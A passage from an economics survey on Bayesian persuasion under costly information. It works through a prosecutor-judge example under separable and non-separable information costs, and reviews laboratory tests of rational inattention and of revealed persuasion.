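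If incriminating evidence is expensive enough, a thorough investigation costs the optimistic type too much, and all types may choose the same investigation. In some of these equilibria, the investigation is less informative than if nobody had seen the file. The required gap between the costs of incriminating and exculpatory evidence is large when information is cheap. By the paper's formula, incriminating evidence has to cost about six times as much as exculpatory evidence when C_b = 0.1. Types can also choose the same investigation under an entropy cost, though possibly only in pairs.

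More information does not benefit the judge in these comparisons, because the prosecutor still brings her only to indifference. She would gain only if she could commit to a stricter standard for conviction.

### A second way to change the verdict

The sender may also be able to pay to change how the receiver responds to a given belief, as in Ozbek's model, where the principal can reduce his agent's bias.

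Suppose the prosecutor can hire advocates after the result is known, and that lowering the judge's threshold from 0.5 to μ costs him b(0.5 − μ). For beliefs μ below 0.5, his payoff before information costs is then the larger of 0 and 1 − b(0.5 − μ). Advocacy replaces the jump in his payoff at 0.5 with a slope that starts where hiring advocates becomes worthwhile.

With an entropy cost of k = 2, advocacy replaces some of the investigation. If b is above about 4.3, he hires no advocates. At b = 4 he chooses the posteriors 0.102 and 0.455, and the advocates make up the difference between 0.455 and 0.5. The expected fall in entropy is 0.080, compared with 0.100 without advocates. At b = 3 he does not investigate and instead pays 0.6 to have the judge convict at the prior, which leaves him with 0.4.

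At k = 12 the effect is reversed. An investigation alone is not worth its cost, and if b = 5, neither is advocacy alone, because lowering the threshold to 0.3 would cost as much as a conviction is worth. But using both is worthwhile. He chooses the posteriors 0.258 and 0.345 and hires advocates only at the second, for a net payoff of 0.055. Ozbek likewise finds that the two instruments can be substitutes or complements.

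Ozbek proves that the principal does at least as well by choosing the second instrument after the posterior is known as by fixing it beforehand. For example, at k = 2 and b = 4, the prosecutor needs advocates in only 56 percent of cases, but he would pay for them in every case if he had to hire them in advance.

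## Finding the optimal signal when the cost is not separable

Suppose the prosecutor's investigation costs G², where G = f2 − f1, and f2 and f1 are again the probabilities of the message "guilty" for guilty and innocent defendants. This cost has no price function, but it can be divided among the posteriors using prices that depend on the whole signal. At the prior of 0.3, the separable cost |G| puts a price of |μ − 0.3|/0.42 on each posterior μ, and multiplying these prices by |G| gives the right total, G². Since G depends on both posteriors, the price of the posterior 0.5 is 0.272 if the other posterior is 0, and 0.227 if the other posterior is 0.1.

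Concavifying with one fixed set of these prices can give the wrong answer. Suppose the prosecutor starts from 0 and 0.5, the posteriors that are best when information is free, and uses the prices that divide up their cost. He is then treating the cost as 0.571|f2 − f1|. Under that cost, 0 and 0.5 are optimal, so concavification returns them again, and he gets 0.600 − 0.327 = 0.273. Yet a slightly weaker investigation would give him 0.276. He misses this because his prices reflect the average cost per unit of G, which is G, whereas reducing G slightly saves 2G per unit.

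### Searching over the conviction rate

Cheng and Kim (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Information Costs*, solve the problem without concavification. Their method works for any cost that never falls when the signal becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense.

The judge has two verdicts, so the prosecutor needs only two messages. If several messages lead to a conviction, he can merge them. The judge will still convict, and the cost cannot rise. His problem is therefore to

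maximise 0.3 f2 + 0.7 f1 − C(f1, f2)

subject to 0.3 f2 ≥ 0.7 f1,

where the constraint keeps the judge's posterior after "guilty" at 0.5 or above.

The next step is to find the lowest-cost signal for a fixed probability of conviction, w = 0.3 f2 + 0.7 f1. If w = 0.5, the prosecutor could incriminate every guilty defendant and two in seven innocent ones. The judge's posterior probability of guilt is then 0.6 or 0, and the cost is 0.510. If the prosecutor lowers f2 and raises f1 to keep w the same, both posteriors move towards the prior and their probabilities do not change. The signal becomes less informative, so its cost cannot rise. He can continue until the posterior after "guilty" falls to 0.5, since below that the judge would acquit. The posteriors are then 0.1 and 0.5, and the cost is 0.227.

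The same argument applies at every w, so some cheapest signal always leaves the judge indifferent when she convicts. This means that 0.3 f2 = 0.7 f1 = w/2, or f2 = w/0.6 and f1 = w/1.4. Only w remains to be chosen. The gap G is 0.952w, so the prosecutor's payoff is

w − 0.907w²,

which is highest at w = 0.551. The best investigation therefore has f2 = 0.919 and f1 = 0.394. It leaves the judge at 0.054 when she acquits, and the prosecutor's payoff is 0.276.

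The method also handles costs that are not increasing transformations of a separable one, such as Cheng and Kim's (f2/f1 − 1)²(1 − (1 − f2)/(1 − f1)). When the judge is indifferent, f2/f1 is 7/3, so the first factor is constant. If the prosecutor's cost is 0.3 times this expression, his payoff is w − 0.508w/(1 − 0.714w). The best w is 0.402, which gives posteriors of 0.165 and 0.5 and a payoff of 0.116.

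With more states or actions, the search involves more than one number, but it can remain manageable. In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2022) study a person who learns for her own use. Assuming that a coin toss between two signals never costs more than the average of their costs, they show that one message per action is enough and that the cost is then a convex function of the probabilities of each action in each state. In a persuasion problem, the receiver must also be willing to follow each recommendation, which adds constraints that are linear in the same probabilities. The sender therefore faces a convex problem, which standard numerical methods can solve.

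### A lower posterior that moves with the prior

At a prior of 0.2, the prosecutor's best w under (f2 − f1)² is 0.142, and the posterior after an acquittal is 0.150, compared with 0.054 at a prior of 0.3. Under an entropy cost measured from the prior, with k = 2, the posterior after an acquittal was 0.102 at both priors. The lower prior requires a larger G for the same w (1.875w instead of 0.952w), so the prosecutor chooses a much weaker investigation. At priors between about 0.308 and 0.5, he incriminates every guilty defendant and uses the posteriors 0 and 0.5, as he would if information were free.

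Cheng and Kim contrast this with uniformly separable costs. Uniformity matters because separability alone doesn't keep the posteriors fixed when the prior changes. Entropy measured from a reference belief of 0.5 is separable at every prior, but the lower posterior also moved under that cost, from 0.13 to 0.15. An analyst who sees the posteriors shift with the prior can therefore rule out a uniformly separable cost but not a separable one.

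At a single prior, the squared cost also differs from the separable cost λ|f2 − f1| in how much information the prosecutor provides. Under the separable cost, his payoff is w − 0.952λw, which is linear in w. He therefore chooses either w = 0 or the maximum, w = 0.6, except at λ = 1.05, where every w in that range is equally good. Under the squared cost, the marginal cost of G is 2G, which rises with accuracy, so he stops where 2G reaches the marginal benefit of 1.05. This gives G = 0.525, the gap between 0.919 and 0.394. His best signal under the squared cost is therefore also one of the best signals under the separable cost 1.05|f2 − f1|.

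### Convex functions of a separable cost

The same link holds whenever the cost is F(I), where I = E_τ[κ(μ)] is a separable cost and F is increasing, convex and smooth. A sender's signal is optimal under F(I) exactly when it is optimal under the separable cost tI, with t = F′(I) calculated at that signal. Lipnowski and Ravid prove a more general version for a person who acts on her own information.

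Suppose τ is optimal under tI, and let τ′ be any other distribution, with separable cost I′. Convexity gives F(I′) ≥ F(I) + t(I′ − I), so

E_τ′[v̂] − F(I′) ≤ (E_τ′[v̂] − tI′) + tI − F(I) ≤ E_τ[v̂] − F(I).

Hence τ is optimal under F(I). Conversely, if some τ′ beats τ under tI, the sender can mix a small probability of τ′ into τ. This raises his payoff under F(I), because to a first approximation that payoff changes in proportion to his payoff under tI. So τ was not optimal under F(I).

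The sender can therefore concavify v̂ − tκ for different values of t until the resulting I satisfies F′(I) = t. A higher t never raises I, and a higher I never lowers F′(I), so the value he needs is higher than the trial t if t < F′(I) and lower if t > F′(I). He can search for it by repeatedly halving the range.

He should not rely on repeatedly replacing t with F′(I), because this may not converge. With the squared cost, starting from t = 0 gives the posteriors 0 and 0.5 and hence t = 1.143. At that t he acquires no information, which returns t to 0, so the calculation cycles between these two values forever.

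Several signals may be optimal at the consistent t. At t = 1.05, the prosecutor is indifferent between not investigating and running an investigation with posteriors 0 and 0.5. If he runs the investigation with probability 0.919 and otherwise sends an uninformative message, G = 0.525. The judge acquits after the uninformative message, so the prosecutor can merge it with the message "innocent", and the merged message gives her a posterior of 0.054. The merger doesn't change the cost, because the cost of a posterior under |f2 − f1| is linear below the prior.

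If I is the fall in entropy from the prior, the solutions already found for a cost of kI can be reused. Let the cost be F(I) = 10I². At k = 2 the prosecutor chose the posteriors 0.102 and 0.5, with I = 0.100. At that I, F′(I) = 20I = 2, so the same posteriors are optimal here, and his payoff is 0.397. At a prior of 0.2, the consistent t, which equals F′(I), falls to about 1.82 and the lower posterior falls to 0.092. A convex F thus removes the invariance of the posteriors to the prior, even when I is uniformly separable. A capacity limit is the extreme case, where F is zero up to the cap and infinite beyond it, and the lower posterior fell further, to 0.083.

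A convex F can also make an extra posterior worthwhile. Recall the firm whose investors need to be 7/8 sure which of two projects is good before they invest. Suppose its cost is 4I², where I is the expected fall in entropy in bits. If each bit cost 2.19, the firm would be indifferent between staying silent and always persuading the investors, so it chooses I to make the marginal cost, 8I, equal 2.19. Its optimal signal moves the investors' belief to 1/8 or 7/8 with probability 0.3 each and leaves it at 1/2 with probability 0.4. No signal with two posteriors does as well. In general, with N states, a sender needs at most N + 1 posteriors, because fixing I at its optimal value adds one constraint to a separable problem.

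Without convexity, a consistent t no longer proves that a signal is optimal. A fixed fee for opening any investigation violates convexity, but the problem is still easy to solve. The sender finds the best signal ignoring the fee, subtracts the fee from the resulting payoff, and compares that with the payoff from buying nothing.

### Several price lists at once

The result for F(I) is part of a wider one. Call a cost *canonical* if it is zero for uninformative signals, never lower for a more informative signal, convex in the distribution of posteriors, and lower semicontinuous (a signal never costs more than the limit of the costs of signals that approach it). *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives its sender a cost of this kind. De Oliveira and Mensch state, adapting a lemma of Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, that a cost is canonical exactly when one can write it as

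c = sup over κ in K of E_τ[κ(μ)],

where K is a set of convex price functions whose highest value at the prior is zero. It is as if the seller of information had several price lists and always charged by the one that made the chosen signal most expensive.

For the squared cost at the prior of 0.3, the lists are

κ_λ(μ) = λ|μ − 0.3|/0.42 − λ²/4, for λ between 0 and 2.

A signal with gap G costs λG − λ²/4 under list λ. This is highest at λ = 2G, where it equals G².

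The sender's problem is now a max–min problem:

max over τ of min over κ of E_τ[v̂(μ) − κ(μ)].

It would be easier in the opposite order. For each list, the sender could concavify v̂ − κ as usual, and then look for the list that leaves him with the least. Reversing the order can never lower the value. The two values are equal under the following conditions, by a standard minimax theorem:

- There are finitely many states, which makes the set of Bayes plausible distributions compact as well as convex.
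- v̂ takes its upper value at each jump, and each κ is lower semicontinuous.
- K contains every weighted average of its members. Adding the averages doesn't change the cost, because an average of two totals is never above the larger one.

With the squared cost, the best payoff against list λ is 0.6 − 4λ/7 + λ²/4 up to λ = 1.05, and λ²/4 after that. The worst list for the sender is λ = 1.05, where this payoff reaches its minimum of 0.276, the payoff found before. This list does not by itself identify the optimal signal, since an uninformative signal is also a best response to it. The sender needs a signal and a list such that the signal is optimal against the list and no other list gives the signal a higher cost.

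The condition on averages matters when there are only a few lists. Let the cost be 0.6 times the larger of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, D(guilty‖innocent) and D(innocent‖guilty), each of which is a separable cost. If only the first applied, the prosecutor would convict 44.9 percent of defendants and get a net payoff of 0.2185. If only the second applied, he would convict 39.6 percent and get 0.2187. With the judge indifferent, the first divergence is larger when he convicts less than 42 percent and the second is larger when he convicts more, so the cost has a kink at 42 percent. His optimum is at the kink, where he uses a test that is right 70 percent of the time in each state and gets 0.2166. This signal is optimal against an average of the lists that puts a weight of about 0.59 on the first divergence and 0.41 on the second.

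Because of the kink, he chooses the same test when the cost is multiplied by any number between about 0.51 and 0.68. If the cost were separable with a smooth price function, he would adjust the test as that number changed.

The squared cost and the larger divergence depart from separability in different ways. Both divergences are zero at the prior, so diluting a signal reduces its cost under the larger divergence proportionally. The lists for the squared cost include a rebate of λ²/4, so dilution reduces that cost more than proportionally. De Oliveira and Mensch show, for finitely many lists, that such rebates rule out an ignorance equivalent, which is a single option that is as good as the whole menu and adds no value when included in it. Suppose the prosecutor, whose best payoff is 0.276, could instead drop the case for something he also values at 0.276. If he tossed a coin to decide between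 dropping the case and using his best signal, he would halve G and incur only a quarter of the cost, which would raise his payoff to 0.345. Any other option he values at 0.276 would also raise his payoff, even if what it yields depends on guilt, so he has no ignorance equivalent.

### f-information

*Modeling information acquisition* introduces a broad class of canonical costs. Under *f-information*, the cost of a signal is

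min over α of Σ_s α(s) f(π(s|ω1)/α(s), …, π(s|ωN)/α(s)),

where α is a probability distribution over messages and f is a convex function that is never negative and is zero when all its arguments are 1. The minimisation finds the one distribution that best approximates the message probabilities in all the states. The cost measures how far those probabilities lie from it, much as a variance measures how far numbers lie from their mean. If the signal is uninformative, α can match it exactly, and the cost is zero.

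Every separable cost belongs to this class. It results from setting f(x) = κ(xμ0) when Σ_ω μ0(ω)x(ω) = 1 and f(x) = ∞ otherwise, where xμ0 is the list of products x(ω)μ0(ω). This forces α(s) to be the total probability of message s, so the cost reduces to the expected value of κ.

A second family, *Csiszár information*, uses f(x) = Σ_ω μ0(ω)φ(x(ω)) for a convex function φ of one variable, and includes the entropy cost. *Modeling information acquisition* proves that, with three or more states and a suitably smooth φ, the entropy cost is the only member that leads to the same choices as some separable cost in every decision problem.

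For a person who acts on her own information, the paper reduces the problem to finding α and one multiplier per state, which solve a smaller max–min problem. A formula based on the convex conjugate of f then gives the probability of each action in each state. Under Csiszár information, once α is known, one can find the multiplier for each state separately. Some optimal choice rule uses at most N + 1 actions.

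A sender can use these results if he first adjusts his payoffs for the receiver's incentives. In the trial, the judge must be willing to convict. Adjusting for this constraint adds its multiplier, m, to the prosecutor's payoff from convicting a guilty defendant and subtracts m from his payoff from convicting an innocent one. Under the entropy cost with k = 2, m is 2.17, so the adjusted payoffs are 3.17 and −1.17. A prosecutor who had these payoffs and chose the verdict himself would run the same investigation as the prosecutor who has to persuade the judge.

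Some members of the class are simpler still. Take φ(x) = ½(x − 1)², which corresponds to Pearson's chi-squared statistic. One can minimise over α by hand, and the cost becomes S + S²/2, where

S = Σ_s √(Σ_ω μ0(ω)π(s|ω)²) − 1.

Each term of the sum is a weighted length of the vector of message probabilities. Lengths are sublinear, so S is separable, and the cost is a convex function of S. We can therefore find the optimal signal by finding a consistent t. If the prosecutor's cost is twice this one, his optimal signal gets 57.2 percent of defendants convicted, and the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is 0.033 when she acquits. His payoff after subtracting the cost is 0.319. The best α puts 0.557 on the incriminating message, slightly less than the message's total probability of 0.572.

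### Costs based on Rényi divergence

Bordoli and Iijima, in their August 2025 paper, start from axioms. They keep Blackwell monotonicity and require that

- a coin toss between two signals costs no more than the average of their costs;
- two independent signals cost no more together than separately;
- k independent copies of the same signal cost exactly k times as much as one.

The costs that satisfy these axioms are the *Max-Rényi* costs. Each is the largest of a set of weighted sums of Rényi divergences, which generalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The only separable Max-Rényi costs are the log-likelihood ratio costs.

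Two special cases are easier to use. A *Max-KL* cost is the largest of several log-likelihood ratio costs, like the larger of two divergences above. Bordoli and Iijima show that the Max-KL costs are the members of the class for which dilution scales the cost in proportion. A *Rényi* cost uses a single divergence. With two states treated symmetrically, it is

−2λ ln Σ_s √(π(s|guilty)π(s|innocent)).

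The sum is 1 for an uninformative signal and 0 for full revelation. For two independent signals the sums multiply, so the costs add. Let I be 1 minus the sum. I is itself a separable cost, and the original cost equals −2λ ln(1 − I), a convex function of I. At λ = 1 the consistent t is about 2.20. The prosecutor's optimal signal then leads the judge to convict 43.5 percent of defendants and to hold a belief of 0.146 in the defendant's guilt when she acquits. The prosecutor's payoff, net of the cost of the signal, is 0.246.

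As with the log-likelihood ratio cost, each repetition of an investigation adds the same amount to this cost, but this cost is infinite only for full revelation. An investigation that sometimes proves innocence can therefore have a finite cost. With posteriors 0 and 0.5 and λ = 1, the cost is 0.847, whereas the log-likelihood ratio cost is infinite.

For Max-Rényi costs outside these special cases, a consistent t may not exist, because these costs are not always functions of a single separable cost. They are still convex and Blackwell monotone, so a sender with finitely many states and actions can numerically solve for the probability of each recommendation.

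## Testing separability against observed choices

When a sender buys tests from a laboratory, an analyst can use the invoices to check directly whether the cost of the tests is separable. The cost of attention can't be observed this way, so economists infer it from people's choices. Most of the evidence for and against separability comes from experiments that do this.

### From choices to beliefs

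The data are the probabilities P(a|ω) with which a person chooses each action a in each state ω. The observer must know the state even when the person does not. In an experiment, a computer sets the state. Caplin and colleagues give an example from outside the laboratory, in which an economist knows whether a shop's price includes sales tax but the shoppers may not.

Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities, as if each action were a message, gives the action's *revealed posterior*, μ_a. If the person takes the same action after several messages, μ_a is the average of the beliefs those messages led to. Caplin and Dean (2015) showed that treating each action as a single message does not affect whether some information cost can explain the data.

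People who make good use of whatever they have learned satisfy a condition called *no improving action switches*. Each action must be the best one available at its revealed posterior:

Σ_ω μ_a(ω)u(a,ω) ≥ Σ_ω μ_a(ω)u(b,ω) for every available action b.

Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and a judge convicts 90 percent of guilty defendants and 50 percent of innocent ones. The revealed posterior probability of guilt given a conviction is 0.27/0.62, or about 0.44. The judge would be right more often if she acquitted everyone she now convicts. No information cost can explain her verdicts, because she misuses the information she has.

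### Exchanging signals and exchanging posteriors

To learn about the cost, one has to compare several decision problems with the same prior. Let g_i(μ) be the best expected payoff available in problem i at the belief μ, and let τ_i be the distribution of revealed posteriors there. *No improving attention cycles* requires that, for any list of problems 1 to n,

Σ_i E_{τ_i}[g_i(μ)] ≥ Σ_i E_{τ_{i+1}}[g_i(μ)],

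where problem n + 1 means problem 1. Passing the signals around the circle leaves their total cost unchanged. If it raised the total payoff, at least one of the original signals was a poor choice. For example, suppose a person guesses the colour of a ball that is equally likely to be red or blue. She is right 80 percent of the time when a correct guess pays 1, and 60 percent of the time when it pays 2. Her expected rewards add up to 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, but exchanging the two signals would give 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Caplin and Dean proved that some cost function, separable or not, explains the data exactly when both conditions hold.

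If the cost is separable, each posterior has its own price, so one can also exchange single posteriors between problems. Denti builds his test on this. From each problem i, take some distribution σ_i over the posteriors revealed there, with weight α_i, and replace it with a distribution ρ_i that has the same average. The exchange must use the same posteriors in the same total amounts, so Σ_i α_iσ_i = Σ_i α_iρ_i. *No improving posterior cycles* requires that no such exchange raise the total payoff:

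Σ_i α_i E_{σ_i}[g_i(μ)] ≥ Σ_i α_i E_{ρ_i}[g_i(μ)].

Suppose the person's revealed posteriors for red are 0.2 and 0.6 when a correct guess pays 1, and 0.3 and 0.8 when it pays 2. Her expected rewards are 0.65 and 1.48, or 2.13 in total. Swapping the whole signals between the two payoffs would lower the total to 2.04, so some cost of information explains her choices.

We can also exchange single posteriors between the two problems. The belief 0.3 is the average of 0.2 and 0.6 with weights 3/4 and 1/4. Guesses from that mixture are right 75 percent of the time, and guesses from 0.3 are right 70 percent of the time. Suppose we replace 0.3 with the mixture in some cases where the reward is 2, and replace the mixture with 0.3 in equally many cases where the reward is 1. Each problem's average belief stays the same, and so does the total cost if the cost is separable. But the more accurate guesses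 now earn 2 instead of 1, so each exchange raises her total expected reward by 0.05. She could have earned more at the same cost, so no separable cost can explain her choices.

Denti proves that, for a finite set of problems, a separable cost explains the data exactly when there are no improving action switches and no improving posterior cycles. An analyst can check the second condition by solving one linear programme. A variant of the programme measures how serious a violation is by finding how much of the revealed posteriors one can make available for exchange before an improvement appears.

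Both exchange tests are simple when the two colours are equally likely and the reward rises. There are no attention cycles if the chance of guessing "red" when the ball is red, minus the chance of guessing "red" when it is blue, does not shrink. Ruling out posterior cycles also requires that neither posterior move towards the prior of 0.5. In the example, the difference grew from 0.30 to 0.48, but the lower posterior moved towards the prior, from 0.2 to 0.3.

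### When the prior or the set of states changes

Uniform separability also requires locally invariant posteriors. If the prior changes to Σ_a w_a μ_a, a weighted average of the optimal posteriors μ_a, the same posteriors must remain optimal, with probabilities w_a. Someone who reaches posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 from a prior of 0.5 should therefore reach 0.2 a third of the time and 0.8 two thirds of the time from a prior of 0.6. If she reaches 0.3 and 0.8 from the prior of 0.6, she violates the condition.

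Caplin and colleagues assume that the observer sees choices in every possible problem and knows when the person is indifferent. Denti needs only finitely many problems and one observed choice rule in each. He tests uniform separability by allowing exchanges of posteriors between problems with different priors. But if the problems differ only in their priors, his test can never fail, because a cost that exactly offsets the benefit of every signal would leave the person indifferent and make any posteriors optimal.

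Denti's test can be very demanding if the rewards change too. Suppose someone learns the colour for certain when red and blue are equally likely. If the reward rises slightly, the test requires her to learn it for certain even if she starts out 99.9 percent sure that the ball is red. Denti finds this counterintuitive because a person who is almost sure may well not bother to look.

Entropy adds *invariance under compression*. If every available action pays the same in state ω as in state ω′, then the person must choose each action equally often in both states:

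P(a|ω) = P(a|ω′) for every action a.

People asked which of two colours is more common violate the condition if they answer more accurately when the difference is larger. Caplin and colleagues prove that, among the strictly convex separable costs they consider, only entropy always satisfies the condition.

Entropy also fixes how accuracy responds to incentives. With two equally likely states, a reward z for a correct guess and a cost of k times the fall in entropy, the probability q of being right satisfies

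ln(q/(1 − q)) = z/k.

Doubling the reward doubles the log odds of a correct guess. Someone who was right 60 percent of the time should now be right 69 percent of the time.

### Experiments with coloured balls

Dean and Neligh (2023) report the main laboratory tests in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Their task used red and blue balls on a screen and was similar to the one in Caplin and Dean's 2013 experiment. Subjects knew the prior and had no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could always find the best option. Each subject faced the same problem repeatedly, so Dean and Neligh could estimate choice probabilities for each state. Their four experiments varied the options, the reward, the prior and the number of states.

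The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention. Adding an option to a menu can make someone more likely to choose an old one if people choose how closely to look, but not if attention is fixed. Suppose one option always pays 50, and another pays slightly more if the state is blue and slightly less if it is red. People have little reason to look at the screen. Adding a bet that pays 100 if the state is red and nothing if it is blue makes looking worthwhile, and people who discover that the state is blue will then choose the second option more often. In a full draft of the paper, Dean and Neligh (2018) report strong evidence of this effect.

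The second experiment had two states and two actions and varied the reward. Eighty-one percent of subjects showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions, so for most of them some cost function can explain the data. Those costs differed greatly from person to person. Dean and Neligh describe the test as undemanding, because its design gives an attentive subject few ways to violate the conditions. As in Caplin and Dean's experiment, accuracy responded less strongly to the reward than the entropy cost implies, both on average and for typical individuals.

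People's response to rewards is also evidence against a fixed capacity for attention. If capacity is fixed, any signal a person uses in one problem is available to her in the others, so the signal she uses in each problem must serve her at least as well there as any signal she uses elsewhere. Paying more for correct guesses in the same task should therefore not make the guesses more accurate. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first general test of models in which limits on perception are fixed from outside.

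In the third experiment, where the prior varied, subjects mostly made good use of their information and showed little sign of neglecting the prior. The evidence on locally invariant posteriors was mixed. Behaviour in the fourth experiment violated invariance under compression, because subjects found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. An earlier draft, Dean and Neligh (2017), included a letter-recognition task. Letters, unlike numbers of balls, have no obvious order of closeness, and invariance under compression was a reasonable approximation in that task.

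Dean and Neligh then looked for costs that fit better than entropy. To allow for closeness, they used a structure from Hébert and Woodford that places each state in one or more neighbourhoods and makes the cost of telling two states apart depend on how many neighbourhoods they share. Hébert and Woodford had shown that such costs can be uniformly separable and still accurately predict behaviour in perceptual experiments. To allow for the weak response to rewards, Dean and Neligh tried a more general form of entropy, which keeps the cost separable, and raising the entropy cost to a power, which makes it non-separable. Both fit the data well when combined with neighbourhoods.

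The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence against entropy costs than for separability. A separable cost can reproduce the weak response if the function of the posterior that defines it rises steeply near certainty. A convex function of the entropy cost can also reproduce it, because its marginal cost rises with the amount of information. The 2017 draft reported more support for separable costs than for entropy. The published abstract claims only that a more flexible generalisation of the entropy model fits best.

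### More actions than states

Denti applied his conditions to Dean and Neligh's data and concluded that separability is a compelling assumption in some situations but not in others. The data as a whole are inconsistent with separability. One difficulty is the number of actions people use. Under a separable cost, a person never needs more actions than states, for the same reason that a sender never needs more posteriors than states.

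Bordoli and Iijima tested separability using two of Dean and Neligh's experiments with two states and three actions. In one, 64 percent of subjects used all three actions, and in the other, 69 percent did. They analyze a similar problem with two equally likely states, an action for each state that pays v if it matches, and a safe action that pays w. For each w, a separable cost makes using all three actions optimal for at most one value of v. The net value of staying at the prior and playing safe would have to exactly equal the net value of learning and then matching. Most subjects are unlikely to have had costs that produced this coincidence.

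The percentages do not show how far the subjects were from separability. A subject counts as using all three actions even if she chose one only a few times. Someone with a separable cost who became tired halfway through, or pressed the wrong button once, would also count. Denti's exchange test uses the choice probabilities, so it is less sensitive to a single slip, though it too treats repeated choices as coming from one stable rule.

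Denti's remedy makes the cost a convex function of a separable cost. With two states, this allows three posteriors to be optimal over a range of rewards instead of at a single one. Bordoli and Iijima's Rényi costs have this form. But abandoning separability is not enough by itself, because their Max-KL costs are not separable and still make three actions optimal only by coincidence in symmetric problems.

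### Attention when someone else's answer is on the way

In a more recent experiment, Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, test a different prediction. They recruited 993 people online in February and March 2025. In the first phase, 600 of them looked at grids of 225 balls and guessed whether a coin had landed heads or tails. A grid had 115 orange balls and 110 purple ones if the coin had landed heads, and the reverse if it had landed tails. Half of the participants earned $0.05 for each correct guess and were right 62.9 percent of the time. The other half earned $1.25 and were right 68.9 percent of the time.

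The better-paid group's reward was 25 times as large, but its log odds of a correct guess were only 1.5 times as large. If everyone had the same entropy cost and cared only about the money, the log odds would also have been 25 times as large, and that group would have made almost no mistakes. Differences between people could explain part of the gap, and so could a wish to do well regardless of pay.

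Choices can also put bounds on a cost without any assumption about its form. For a person with the average accuracies, the extra six percentage points were worth gaining at $1.25 per correct guess but not at $0.05, so they must have cost between 0.3 and 7.5 cents per grid. The better-paid group spent about 12 seconds longer on each grid.

In the second phase, another 393 people looked at a grid and made an unpaid guess. They then saw a first-phase participant's guess about the same coin toss and made a final guess for $0.50. They knew in advance that they would see the other guess and how much the other person had earned for being right.

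Suppose the other person is right with probability q. Dasaratha and He consider separable costs that treat the two states alike and always increase with certainty, a class that includes entropy and the drift-diffusion model. A person with such a cost should either learn nothing and copy the other person's guess, or learn enough to be right with probability above q and ignore that guess. Information that leaves her less accurate than the other person never changes her final answer, so she should not acquire it. If she is more accurate, the other guess never changes her answer. Mixing the two strategies is optimal only at one value of q.

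Participants did not behave this way. Among those who spent at least ten seconds on the grid, 20 percent switched when the other person's guess contradicted their own. Participants also spent less time on the grid when the other person had earned only $0.05 and was therefore less reliable, although they should have spent at least as much.

The lack of extra attention is weak evidence against separability, because only 55 percent of participants correctly predicted that the better-paid group would be more accurate. The switching is stronger evidence, since the prediction holds for almost any belief about q. But the prediction also assumes that people can choose any signal they like. Someone who counts balls cannot decide in advance how sure she will be when she stops, and if she is unsure of her count, she has good reason to follow another person. The first guess was also unpaid, so some participants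 may have made it carelessly. Dasaratha and He conclude that their subjects are not fully rational, or that one must relax either separability or the assumption of full flexibility.

### From attention to investigations

All of these experiments measure the effort of reading a screen. A sender's cost is often something else, such as a fee for a forensic test or the expense of running a clinical trial. Fatigue might make each further unit of attention more costly, but that is no reason to expect the same when a laboratory charges a fixed fee per sample. Evidence against separable attention costs is therefore not evidence against separable fees. Evidence for a uniformly separable attention cost would not justify assuming one for trials either, because Denti and colleagues found that such costs conflict with costs on experiments.

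Some of the findings probably do apply to investigations. Similar states are harder to distinguish statistically as well as visually, so a sender estimating a drug's effect needs more patients to tell a 10 percent improvement from 11 percent than from 30 percent. Flexibility may be even more limited for a sender, who can often choose only among a few existing tests.

The exchange tests also work for senders, with the sender's payoff v̂_i replacing g_i. This requires knowing how much the sender values the receiver's actions. Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor in a minor case and 2 in a major one, with a prior of 0.3 and the same judge in both. He runs the investigation with posteriors 0 and 0.5 in the minor case, and the weaker one with posteriors 0.1 and 0.5 in the major case. His expected payoffs before costs are 0.6 and 1.0. Exchanging the investigations would give him 0.5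 and 1.2, a higher total, so no cost function explains his choices if each investigation costs the same in both cases. Applying the test to real prosecutors would require many comparable cases with known outcomes and some way of establishing who was guilty.

### Detecting a persuader

Often an analyst sees only the receiver's choices and does not know what the sender wants, or whether there is a sender. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* gives conditions under which some sender with free information could have produced those choices. The analyst knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs and sees her choice probabilities in one or more menus. A sender who is indifferent to everything would explain any data, so the paper assumes the sender provides information only if doing so makes him strictly better off.

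The receiver must again have no improving action switches. The other condition concerns ways of rearranging her posteriors without changing what happens. Let π_i(a) be the probability of action a and μ_{i,a} its posterior in menu i, after any reweighting of the actions she uses there. Let π̃_i(a,μ) be an alternative that recommends a at beliefs μ where it is optimal for her. The condition rules out alternatives and weights β_i ≥ 0 such that

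Σ_i β_i π_i(a) μ_{i,a} = Σ_i β_i Σ_μ π̃_i(a,μ) μ for every action a,

Σ_a π_i(a) μ_{i,a} = Σ_a Σ_μ π̃_i(a,μ) μ for every menu i with positive weight,

and some alternative puts positive probability on the prior in a menu where the receiver originally learned something. The first equation keeps the joint probabilities of actions and states the same across menus, so it leaves any sender's total payoff unchanged. The second keeps the average belief in each menu the same. If the original signals were optimal, the sender could not get the same payoff while sometimes leaving the receiver at the prior, where he would benefit from persuading her. It is enough to check the prior and the corners of the regions where each action is optimal, so the test is a finite set of linear inequalities.

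For example, suppose the prior is 0.3 and the judge's revealed posteriors are 0.1 when she acquits and 0.5 when she convicts. Splitting the posterior 0.1 into 0 with probability 2/3 and 0.3 with probability 1/3 does not change the joint probabilities of verdicts and guilt, because she still acquits at both. But she is now sometimes at the prior, where a sender who gains from persuasion could do better by giving her more information. If information were free, he would therefore not have chosen the original posteriors.

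Yet these are almost exactly the posteriors of 0.102 and 0.5 that the prosecutor chose when information cost him twice the fall in entropy. The test can therefore fail even when there is a sender, if information is costly to him. To cover such cases, the conditions would have to include the sender's cost.

The test for persuasion and the tests for inattention can give different results. In one of the paper's examples, the prior is 0.3 and the receiver has two menus. In the first menu, her best payoff is 0.1 if she is certain the state is 0 and 0.4 if she is certain it is 1. In the second, these payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4. At the prior, she can get at most 0 from either menu. In the data, she learns the state perfectly in the first menu and learns nothing in the second.

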